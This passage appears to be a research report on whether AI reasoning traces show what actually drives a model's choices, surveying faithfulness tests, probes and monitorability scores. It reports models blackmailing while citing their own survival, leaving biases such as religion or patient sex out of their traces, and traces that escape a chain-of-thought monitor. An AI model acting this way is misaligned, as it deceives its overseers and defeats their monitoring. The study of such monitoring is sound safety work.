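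Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, used a different method and found that the direction was the harder part. Their test resembles a game of Twenty Questions about the central idea of a recent paper. A model that hasn't seen the paper asks multiple-choice questions and gives each answer a probability. A second model, which has been given the idea, selects the answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of *p*, it counts as −log₂ *p* bits. An answer given a 50% probability counts as one bit, and one given 1% counts as almost seven. The total measures how much help the first model needed to reach the idea.

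Claude Opus 5 reached the central idea of 74 of 87 papers. On average, it needed 56.8 bits to arrive at a concrete idea in the right direction and another 15.4 to identify the paper's defining mechanism. About 15 of the 56.8 bits came from opening questions whose answers the test set as equally likely, so they measure little of the model's judgment. Even without those, the direction took more than twice as many bits as the mechanism.

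Both results can be true. *IdeaTaste* gives a group of agents credit for covering directions that a whole community pursued, and large groups of agents and papers will overlap in many places. *Priced Guidance* requires the model to find the direction of one particular paper, which is much harder because many other directions are also reasonable. The directions in *IdeaTaste* are also coarser, since each consists only of a task and a method. A model may be familiar with the directions in a field and still be poor at predicting which one a given team will take.

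More reasoning helped little in *Priced Guidance*. On 40 papers that Wen, Ma and Liang used while developing the test, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from high to maximum increased the median number of bits needed to find the direction from 45.0 to 54.6, although the model succeeded on one more paper. For Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, the median fell slightly, from 48.9 to 46.6 bits. Combining two separate runs of Opus 5 lowered its median from 45.0 to 41.6 bits. Finding a direction may benefit more from trying several lines of thought in parallel than from extending one. But these experiments can't show that a reasoning trace is unnecessary, because even the lower settings involved a lot of reasoning.

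### Who chooses directions at AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "People still set our research priorities" and that people judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its agents do a great deal of other research work, and by mid-August they were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in to steer them at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

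OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into the categories on Epoch AI's list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This fits with people making the decisions, but token counts are a poor measure of influence over a choice. An agent may need only a sentence to recommend one of two projects, far less text than it would produce in six hours of writing code. If researchers usually accepted such recommendations, agents would be shaping the company's priorities while adding little to the share of tokens classed as planning.

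Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar division of labour. In one project, agents designed all their own experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic reports that its Claude models still have large gaps in choosing goals, and that people are, for now, better at judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

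Anthropic also tested smaller decisions from real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

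These are mostly tactical choices, and the test scored the suggested step without examining how the model arrived at it. But Anthropic describes everyday research as largely a chain of such decisions. An agent has to wait for the result of one experiment before choosing the next, and the result arrives as text that a monitor can also read. The agent could still make each choice in a single unwritten judgment. Over dozens of experiments, these small choices could take a project in a new direction that the agent never argued for in any trace.

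## How can one test whether the written reasoning produced the choice?

A trace can contain a good argument for a choice that the model would have made anyway. To test whether the reasoning produced the choice, researchers alter the trace and check whether the choice changes. They can also look for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from the text, before the model writes it.

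*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains early versions of most of the tests on written reasoning. It used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. The model is long out of date, but researchers still use the procedures.

### Answering without a trace

The simplest test is to get the model's answer twice, once directly and once after it writes out its reasoning. The model Lanham and colleagues tested scored 96% both ways on easy school science questions. On algebra problems, writing out its reasoning first raised its score from 28% to 43%.

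A score can stay almost the same even when answers change, though. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing out the reasoning raised the score by only one point, yet the answers depended on that reasoning more than they did in any other test except algebra. A choice between research directions has no score, so a researcher has to count how often the choice itself changes.

That count can mislead because a model that samples its words may choose differently on two runs, even if both include a trace. If it chooses A 70% of the time after a trace, two independent runs with traces will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the same model always chose A when answering directly, its direct answers would disagree with its answers after a trace only 30% of the time, even though writing the trace had lowered its chance of choosing A from 100% to 70%. The researcher therefore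 has to compare how often the model chooses A with and without a trace.

Reading the model's probabilities makes that comparison more precise. In the notation used earlier, with *p* for the prompt and *c* for the trace,

average chance of A after a trace = Σ P(*c* | *p*) × P(A | *p*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all the traces the model might write. If this average differs from the chance of A right after the prompt, writing a trace affected the choice. If the two are equal, the traces may still matter. Suppose the direct chance of A is 50%, half of the traces raise it to 95% and the other half lower it to 5%. The average stays at 50%, although each trace nearly settles the choice.

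If a model chooses differently after writing out its reasoning, that doesn't prove the written reasons changed the choice, because every extra token also gives the model another forward pass. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the extra passes alone helped by replacing traces with rows of dots, and their model's accuracy didn't improve. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that replaces the trace with just three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In this report's terms, that measures whether the choice depended on the trace.

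If the model makes the same choice without writing a reasoning trace, it could have reached that choice without one, but it may still have used the trace it wrote. Checking whether it did requires tests on a trace the model has already written.

### Cutting the trace short

In early answering, a researcher cuts off the written reasoning after a chosen sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability it gives each option. Repeating this at several points shows how the model's preference develops.

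Suppose two models both choose the execution agent (A) over the verification tasks (B). One chose A immediately, while the other leaned towards B until it estimated, between the first and second quarters of its trace, that B would take four times as much computing time. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Chance of answering "A" after this share of the trace | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
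|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided at once | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Changed its mind after the cost estimate | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses the same five cut points and counts a model as committed from the first point at which its final choice takes the lead and then keeps it. By that definition, the first model committed at 0% and the second at 50%. The paper applied this test to image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, had answered wrongly. On average, the model had committed to its wrong answer by the midpoint in 33.8% of these cases.

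The final choice has to keep its lead because an early answer can be unstable. In the arithmetic experiments in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often give the right answer straight after the prompt, but they became less able to partway through the written reasoning and settled on it only near the end.

When testing research choices, the researcher should make the last cut in the trace before it names a choice, because otherwise the model may just copy the letter. The researcher should also repeat the test with the two directions swapped and the letters in the trace changed to match. If the probability of "A" early in the trace is 0.90 in both orders, the model favours the first position and has no preference between the directions yet.

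Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short after each sentence to see whether the answer changed. On three of their tests, the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined early answering with two other measures to test DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the model that chose the execution agent. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each partial trace and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. If the probe and the forced answers match the final answer well before the monitor can identify it, the model has kept writing without revealing the answer it would already give.

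This happened often on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall. When DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned over 90% probability to one option from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions that take several steps, the model's text mostly indicated an answer about as early as the probe did.

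Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the trace. A gap near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty made less difference.

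The science questions were hard because they took several steps, but choosing a research direction may be hard because the available cues are weak. Extra steps may not help with that, so the difficulty of the choice doesn't show that models must reason their way to it.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They took reasoning traces from three mid-sized models working on mathematics, logic puzzles and the same science questions, and cut each trace after every sentence. Confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For GPT-OSS 20B on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Google's Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23% of its trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

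Scalena and colleagues concluded that model family affects when a model commits to an answer more than task difficulty does, whereas Boppana and colleagues had stressed difficulty. Part of the disagreement may come from how Scalena and colleagues chose traces. They dropped every trace for a question the model could answer correctly without writing, and Boppana and colleagues found the most early commitment on those questions. Because of this filter, the percentages also don't show how often a model has decided before it starts to write. The first model in the table above would probably not have been in the sample.

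Early answering has a further weakness, which Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. Forcing an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. A model that picks A when forced to stop might have chosen B if it had continued reasoning.

### Changing a stated reason

Another approach is to alter the trace rather than remove it. Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one algebra trace, they changed 24% to 20%. The model carried the error through, got 6% instead of the correct 7.2%, and picked a wrong option. On easy science questions, such mistakes rarely changed the answer.

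If changing a model's trace changes its answer, the model was reading the trace, but it may not have needed it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small models that had to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. When they replaced a correct trace with dots, the models changed their answers in 2% to 14% of cases, so they could usually answer without it. When they replaced it with a subtly wrong trace that implied the opposite answer, the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases.

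An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored or corrected the edit. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into a model's trace in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak private information. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had little effect on what the model did. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some eliminated the harmful behaviour. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding text badly. If a researcher rewrites GPT-OSS 120B's sentence about complex ideas and it still chooses A, the sentence may not have mattered, or the edit may have been unconvincing.

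Deleting the sentence has a different problem, because the model can write the point again from the project description, which still says that ideas with longer reasoning ran less often.

A researcher can instead supply what the model says a rejected candidate lacked and check whether its choice changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave six open models encyclopedia-style questions with short profiles of the possible answers. He asked each model to pick an answer and say what was missing from a candidate it had ruled out. He then added the missing fact to that candidate's profile and asked again in a new session.

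In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a 1921 film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. It didn't switch when he added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season. (The date was false, but the model's complaint had only been that the profile lacked one.)

Across about 380 questions put to three of the models, adding the missing fact switched the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. The stated reasons therefore seem to influence the choice somewhat, but the net difference is only about 5% of the questions. Three other models showed a smaller difference, 10 cases to 6, which could easily be chance.

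It also mattered which candidate's profile Rastogi added a sentence to. With six candidates, adding the same irrelevant sentence was more likely to switch the choice to a candidate the model had named than to one it had never mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. The named candidate was probably the runner-up, so almost any change to its profile could have switched the choice to it. The added facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences, which may have inflated their effect. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision. In about a third of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

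Of these experiments, this one is the closest to rejecting a research direction. To test whether GPT-OSS 120B rejected the verification tasks because they wouldn't help complex ideas run, a researcher could add a sentence saying that they would, and compare its effect with that of an irrelevant sentence about the same project. But with only two directions, the rejected one is always the runner-up. Separating the effect of the reason from the effect of attaching it to the runner-up would require a third direction that the model hadn't discussed.

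### Letting the model write again

A researcher can avoid unnatural edits by resampling, which means cutting the trace off partway and letting the model finish it many times. Because the model writes all the new text, the continuations are ones it might really have produced.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in twenty reasoning traces affected the final answer. The traces were on difficult mathematics problems and averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from continuations in which the model wrote something else in its place. They excluded replacements that meant nearly the same thing.

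Calculations appeared to matter most when Bogdan and colleagues used early answering, forcing an answer after each sentence, but sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they let the model continue. Once a model has planned to work something out, it will probably do the calculation whatever the next sentence is, so the earlier plan has a larger effect on its final answer.

The second invented model shows the difference. If forced to answer a quarter of the way through its trace, it would choose A only 31% of the time. Suppose a researcher instead lets it continue from that point 100 times. It estimates the costs in 90 of those runs and, as a result, chooses A in 85. So the model would probably choose B if stopped at the quarter mark, but will very likely choose A if it continues.

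If we compared all 85 of those choices with runs that keep the original cost estimate, the estimate would look unimportant, because the model nearly always writes one. The ten runs that never mention cost are more informative. If only three of them end in A, the estimate probably matters a great deal.

To test this, Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until an idea stops reappearing, count the attempts, and then measure the effect of its complete absence. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. That idea was easy to remove, and removing it hardly changed how often they resorted to blackmail. Sentences in which they planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The models' stated concern for survival therefore seems to have been mostly a rationalization.

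This method isn't a perfect experiment either, because the researcher selects runs for what they contain and doesn't control everything that led to them. Runs that never mention cost may differ in other ways. For instance, the model may have identified a strength of B early on and stopped comparing costs.

Macar and colleagues also applied resampling to a decision that depends on weighing considerations. Qwen3-8B, the model that Mule and colleagues trained to compare research methods, read a CV and decided whether to offer an interview. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of each CV, let the model continue once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. They defined a sentence's effect as

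effect = P(yes | trace up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | trace up to the sentence before),

averaged over the group. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified made rejection considerably more likely. A written consideration can therefore influence a judgment that requires no long calculation.

Resampling reveals little when the answer never varies, so the CV experiment had to use CVs on which the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. If GPT-OSS 120B chose the execution agent in all 100 runs, it might have decided before writing, or it might have found the same convincing argument every time. Cutting the reasoning off at several points and forcing an answer at each could help to tell which.

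### Reading the answer before the trace begins

Researchers can use a probe to check for a decision before the model has written anything. Cox and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then predicted the model's answer to a new question from how closely its activations aligned with that direction.

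They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random question the model will answer "yes" above a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes' AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and at least 0.993 for whether a social action was acceptable. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles, the task on which writing out reasoning generally helped the models most.

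A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but the model may not use that information. The probe might have picked up a property of the question that usually goes with one answer. Cox and colleagues therefore added the probe's direction to the models' activations while the models were writing, which is called steering. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did.

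Some of the resulting traces invented facts to support the new answer. One model, steered towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other traces stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. But Cox and colleagues kept steering until the model had given its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly as well as through an early judgment.

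*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, removing the direction that represents the answer. In one model based on DeepSeek-R1, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases on a logic task. The result again suggests that models use at least some of the information such methods detect.

The evidence for early decisions is weaker in models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues' probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than a random push. The researchers suggest that such models make more of their decisions in the reasoning trace, though a different way of steering might have worked better.

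A probe for research choices would also need a different design. Cox and colleagues' tasks had answers that meant the same thing in every question, such as "plausible", whereas each pair of research directions contains two new projects. Boppana and colleagues had a similar problem because their probes had to predict a letter whose meaning changed with every question. Simple probes on single tokens performed near chance, but probes that combined activations from many tokens worked. Training such a probe requires many examples of the model's own choices, but it doesn't require knowing which choices were correct. Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs would be too few, but Mule and colleagues' 10,619 training pairs might be enough.

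### Why an early lean is not proof of rationalization

Suppose a third invented model also chooses the execution agent, and its chances of answering "A" at the five cut points are 0.88, 0.89, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98, much like those of the model that decided at once. The third model also estimates the costs a third of the way through, finds that A is cheaper, and becomes slightly more confident.

Suppose a researcher reverses the estimate in both traces, so that A costs four times as much as B, and lets each model continue. The model that decided at once still chooses A 87% of the time, while the third model chooses it only 20% of the time. The third model was using its trace to check a first guess, and although the original estimate confirmed that guess, a bad result would usually have overturned it. Cutting the trace can't reveal this, because it only shows what happens when the check confirms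 the guess.

People also rely on this kind of check. Klein's fire commanders tested plans by imagining how they would play out. When a plan passed, an observer would have seen the same decision before and after the thinking, but the commander would have changed the plan if it had failed.

Cox and colleagues' results fit this description. Their models usually gave the same answer with or without a reasoning trace, yet contrary reasoning could often change it. They describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning the model could still give it up. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was about 90% confident in an answer about Python code, but changed it after considering the difference between two versions of the language.

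Text written after a model has apparently settled on an answer can still affect that answer. Scalena and colleagues added small errors to the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition mathematics. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the commitment point, the model kept its answer 95% of the time, but when they altered half, it did so only 72% of the time. They call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That is a fair description of the original text, but the later text evidently still influenced the model, and enough errors in it could change the answer.

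A model that keeps writing after an early decision may be following the prompt's required format rather than pretending to deliberate. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that models often formed a preference early and then filled in lines that a template required. Trehan and Chopra's prompt also required their models to write out a thought process, so a model that had already decided would still have had to write something.

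To tell whether the written reasoning checks the choice or rationalizes it, a researcher has to give the model a good reason to change its mind and see whether it does. A weak reason would not be enough, since a model that abandons a sound choice after any contrary sentence is merely suggestible. For the execution agent, a realistic cost estimate that favours the verification tasks would be a better test than an unsupported statement that they are more promising.

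### Using the tests on research directions

None of these studies tested choices between research directions. Most used questions with known answers, but few of the procedures need an answer key. Scalena and colleagues, for example, tracked when a model reached its own final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

An experiment on Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs would be practical with an open model. Generating 100 traces for every pair in both orders would take 16,000 runs. Picking one ten-sentence trace per pair and order, then letting the model continue 100 times from each sentence, would add 160,000 shorter runs. Researchers could also change one detail of the project description to look for influences that never appear in the traces. Outsiders can't apply probes to closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5, because they have no access to the activations.

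Agents that find their own research directions would be harder to test. Scalena and colleagues didn't study agents that use tools or work on long tasks, and they note that such work may have no single final answer or clear point at which the agent commits to a choice. A researcher would first have to pick a decision to test, such as an agent's choice to start one experiment instead of another.

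## When the reasoning is needed, does it name what decided the choice?

Even if the tests described above show that an agent needed its reasoning trace to choose a research direction, a monitor may not find the reason for the choice in the trace. The agent may have needed the trace for only one part of the job, such as working out costs, while something it never wrote down settled the choice.

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues published experiments in which models needed a reasoning trace to reach certain answers, yet the traces left out factors that had influenced those answers. They describe these as the first experiments to catch models doing this. The 2025 argument for reading traces doesn't rule this out, because its claim is only that some of the reasoning behind a hard answer will appear in the text.

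### Four levels of need

Bürger and colleagues think that whether a task needs a trace depends on what the monitor is checking for, so they consider the question too crude and distinguish four levels instead. These levels can be applied to a hypothetical research agent that has to pick one of 40 candidate directions. One direction carries the note "proposed by a famous laboratory", and the monitor has to determine whether the note influenced the pick.

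At level 0, the agent can make its pick without writing anything. Its trace may therefore be a rationalization.

At level 1, the agent needs a trace to reach its pick, but it may not need the trace to take the note into account. For example, it might have to work out in writing which directions fit the budget, then favour the famous laboratory's proposal in the single forward pass that produces the answer.

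At level 2, the agent needs the trace to process the note itself, because the note can take effect only through the written work. For example, the note might lead the agent to write that a direction has a 20% chance of success instead of 15%. Every later calculation would then depend on the higher figure, but the agent would never have to mention the laboratory.

At level 3.*m*, the agent has to devote at least *m* forward passes in a row mainly to the note. This might happen if the prompt gave only a person's name, so the agent had to work out which laboratory she belongs to, what that laboratory has achieved and whether its record matters here. Even then, the agent might not write about the laboratory, since a model can write unrelated words while it works something out internally.

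Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At level 1 and above, the agent couldn't have made its pick without writing, so the trace can't be a rationalization of a pick made beforehand.

### Measuring an influence the model doesn't mention

A researcher can measure the note's influence by running the agent many times with the note and many times without it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Bürger and colleagues write the chance of a chosen target answer as *p* with two subscripts. The first is 1 if the note is present and 0 if it is absent. The second is 1 if the model writes a trace and 0 if it answers directly. Here the target answer is the direction that carries the note, so

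- *p*₁₁ is the chance of picking it with the note and a trace,
- *p*₀₁ is the chance of picking it without the note but with a trace,
- *p*₁₀ is the chance of picking it with the note but no trace.

Suppose the agent picks this direction in 500 of 1,000 runs with the note and in 350 of 1,000 runs without it. These numbers are invented. The total effect of the note is

TE = *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁ = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.

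Dividing by *p*₁₁ gives the smallest share of the 500 picks that the note can have influenced:

R = TE / *p*₁₁ = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30.

If the note makes the pick less likely, R is zero. Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction. The agent made about 350 picks without the note, so other reasons can account for about that many of the 500 picks, but not for the remaining 150.

The true share may be much higher than 30%. The agent could have relied on the note in all 500 runs, even though other reasons would have led it to the same pick in 350 of them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the same problem. Researchers can't generally identify which outcomes an intervention caused, so the paper uses an upper and a lower bound.

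The last ingredient is the articulation rate, the share of the 500 traces in which the agent gives the note as a reason. Suppose it does so in 30 traces, a rate of 0.06. The monitorability score is then

M = min(1, articulation rate / R) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2.

A score of 1 would mean the agent cites the note at least as often as the note must have influenced it. The score here is 0.2 because the note influenced at least 150 picks and the agent cited it in only 30, so at least 120 influenced picks didn't mention it. Because R is a minimum, the score can overstate how often the agent reports the note's influence. If the note influenced all 500 picks, the agent reported it only 6% of the time.

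Nobody can say which 120 traces are at fault. Deleting the note and rerunning the agent to see whether its pick changes wouldn't reliably identify them, because a small change in the prompt can lead the agent to sample different words even if it treats the change as irrelevant. Bürger and colleagues point out that this test could even give opposite results for two identical traces. The score therefore describes a model's traces as a whole and can't be used to judge a single trace.

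A perfect score also isn't proof of honesty. An agent that cited all its information as influential every time would get one.

### Why two options are too few

The score counts at level 1 only if *p*₁₀ is below 0.01, the strict threshold that Bürger and colleagues set for a needed trace. Two-option choices like Trehan and Chopra's can rarely meet it, because guessing alone gives each option a 50% chance. A choice would qualify only if the model's preference almost completely reversed after it wrote its reasoning, and we would learn little about ordinary choices from such cases.

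A list of 40 directions makes the test possible, but random guessing would still pick each direction 2.5% of the time. The target falls below 1% only if the direct answers strongly favour other directions.

A researcher could still attach the note to one option in each of Trehan and Chopra's pairs and calculate a level 0 score. A low score would show that the traces omit an influence, but not whether the model needed those traces, so rationalization would remain a possible explanation.

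### Diagnoses and athletes

Bürger and colleagues chose three tasks that have many possible answers and on which models do much better with a trace. In one, the model reads 22 facts about a thyroid patient and chooses among ten diagnoses. In another, it reads an interview with a synthetic patient and chooses among 48 diseases. In the third, it reads eight facts about an Olympic athlete, such as height, weight and host city, and guesses which of 14 sports the athlete competed in. The target answer was always the correct one.

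They tested two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models, the largest of which has 31 billion parameters. To measure a fact's influence, they deleted the sentence that contained it. An initial screen with fewer traces ruled out facts that clearly made little difference. For the rest, they sampled 1,000 traces with the fact and 1,000 without it, and kept only cases in which the fact raised the chance of the correct answer by more than 8 percentage points. They then sampled a second batch of the same size to measure R and the articulation rate. Reusing the first batch would have biased the scores downwards, because effects that passed the 8-point threshold partly by luck would have looked larger than they were.

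Another language model classified every trace that ended in the correct answer by whether it left the fact out, only repeated it, or used it in the reasoning. Only using the fact counted as naming an influence, because models often begin by restating the whole record. The classifications matched the researchers' labels about 93% to 95% of the time. In doubtful cases the researchers labelled a fact as used, which made omissions harder to find.

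The clearest omissions came from Qwen3-8B on the thyroid patients. Among correct answers for which the model needed its trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a line about a "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Thyroxine is a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe as a drug. The model almost never gave either fact as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. In the sample records that Bürger and colleagues print, the line records only that the patient has no query about thyroxine use, so a monitor seems unlikely to guess that it mattered.

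Qwen3-8B also under-reported the influence of age and sex on the 48-disease task. For the athletes, it seemed to under-report only the host city, but that result wasn't statistically significant. So these models leave out some influences but not others, depending on the task and the fact.

The tasks were harmless, and the models were small by 2026 standards. The experiments took about 5,000 hours on powerful AI chips, which is why Bürger and colleagues didn't test larger models. A frontier model might name more or fewer of its influences.

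### How an unnamed fact gets into the answer

The thyroid results show that the model needed its trace, but it could still have taken the patient's sex into account at the last moment, as the agent did with the note in the example for level 1. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took traces that Qwen3-8B had written without knowing the patient's sex. They used early answering at 20 points in each trace to find where the model had settled on its answer. At that point they put the patient's sex back into the prompt, but kept the trace and the model's stored internal record of it unchanged. The model then had a single forward pass to use the new fact.

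The patient's sex had only about 7% of its total effect when it arrived this late, and the thyroxine line had about 14%. Most of the influence therefore had to enter while the model was writing, which puts these omissions at level 2 or above. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from 13 patient records for sex and 14 for the thyroxine line, all with the same diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues don't know how the patient's sex influences the model's answer. It might subtly tilt the written reasoning towards one answer. The model might also apply the right normal range for a blood test, which may differ between men and women, without writing that it had done so. Or it might reason explicitly about the patient's sex internally but leave this out of the text.

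One of the printed cases illustrates the first two possibilities. A 61-year-old man had a mild thyroid problem, with his hormone level still normal. Given his full record, the model wrote that his reading of 114 was within the normal range and made the correct diagnosis. When the researchers deleted his sex, it called the same reading "a bit low" and diagnosed a more advanced form of the disease. It did the same when they deleted his age instead. Both changes may have been due to chance, so the case can't show that his sex made the difference.

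If influences do work this way, a monitor would see a real reason, since the model's interpretation of 114 probably did affect its diagnosis. But the monitor couldn't see why the model called the number normal in one trace and low in another. In research, the note about the famous laboratory might similarly lead an agent to call a flat result a temporary setback when it would otherwise have called it a dead end.

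### Unmentioned influences on other decisions

Models also describe the same evidence differently in lending decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job candidates, loan applications and university admissions. A language model suggested attributes that might matter, and the researchers compared pairs of applications that differed in only one. They reported an attribute as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

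Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

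The unmentioned biases in the study shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 points. These are averages over all applications, many of them presumably clear-cut, so the effect on borderline cases could be larger. Two Gemma models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, without citing the tone as a reason. A model that reads research proposals might do the same, so it was sensible of Trehan and Chopra to reword all their options in one style.

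Arcuschin and colleagues also found many influences that the models did discuss, such as an applicant's international experience. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related attribute in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. The attribute still influenced Grok. The study didn't test whether the models needed their traces, so it provides evidence only at level 0.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Opus 4.5. They added an irrelevant detail to a prompt without telling the model to use it. For example, a user choosing between two flights might mention in passing that people had criticised one airline's treatment of its workers. The models switched their choice in 31% to 53% of cases. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning traces to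 see whether the detail had played a role.

| Task | Influences the monitor detected |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing | 57% |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 93% |

Duzan and Stickland told the monitor which detail to look for, which made detection easier in one respect. For the everyday choices and the exam questions, its detection rate was still 41 to 46 points lower than when the prompt ordered the model to act on the same detail and hide it. The rate was 11 points lower for the ratings and about the same for coding. Some of the switches the monitor missed may have happened by chance, but they had first checked that the models' choices were stable without the added detail.

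Of these tasks, choosing between two everyday options is most like choosing between two research directions, and the monitor did badly on it. A system prompt meant to fix this told the models to base their analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. The models switched almost as often as before, but the share of influences the monitor detected fell to 5%. A research team that tells its agent to judge proposals purely on scientific merit might likewise get traces that discuss only scientific merit, with little change in the agent's choices.

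### Do famous laboratories get better marks?

The note about the famous laboratory is invented, but researchers have tested the effect of similar information in peer review. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing only the author's name and university. All nine favoured highly ranked universities over lower-ranked ones, but much of this preference did not show in the whole-number ratings. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number rating under both kinds of university in 94% of comparisons. When the researchers instead averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, the highly ranked university received the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the lower score in 27%.

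The models sometimes gave the university as a reason. One wrote, "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign." Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected examples of such remarks but don't report how often the models made them, so we can't calculate a monitorability score from their results. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Prestige over merit* that institutional prestige influenced a simulated editor and reviewers more than the author's gender or race did.

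Prestige doesn't affect every model in this way. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas, the accuracy of their trained GPT-4.1 barely changed. That model had learned from thousands of results, unlike the models acting as reviewers. The 15-point effect in the invented example is therefore only an illustration.

### Is it enough to name the main factors?

One objection to these studies is that they set too high a standard for a trace. No short text can report everything a model computed, and an account can leave out minor influences and still be accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that researchers often mistake an incomplete trace for an unfaithful one.

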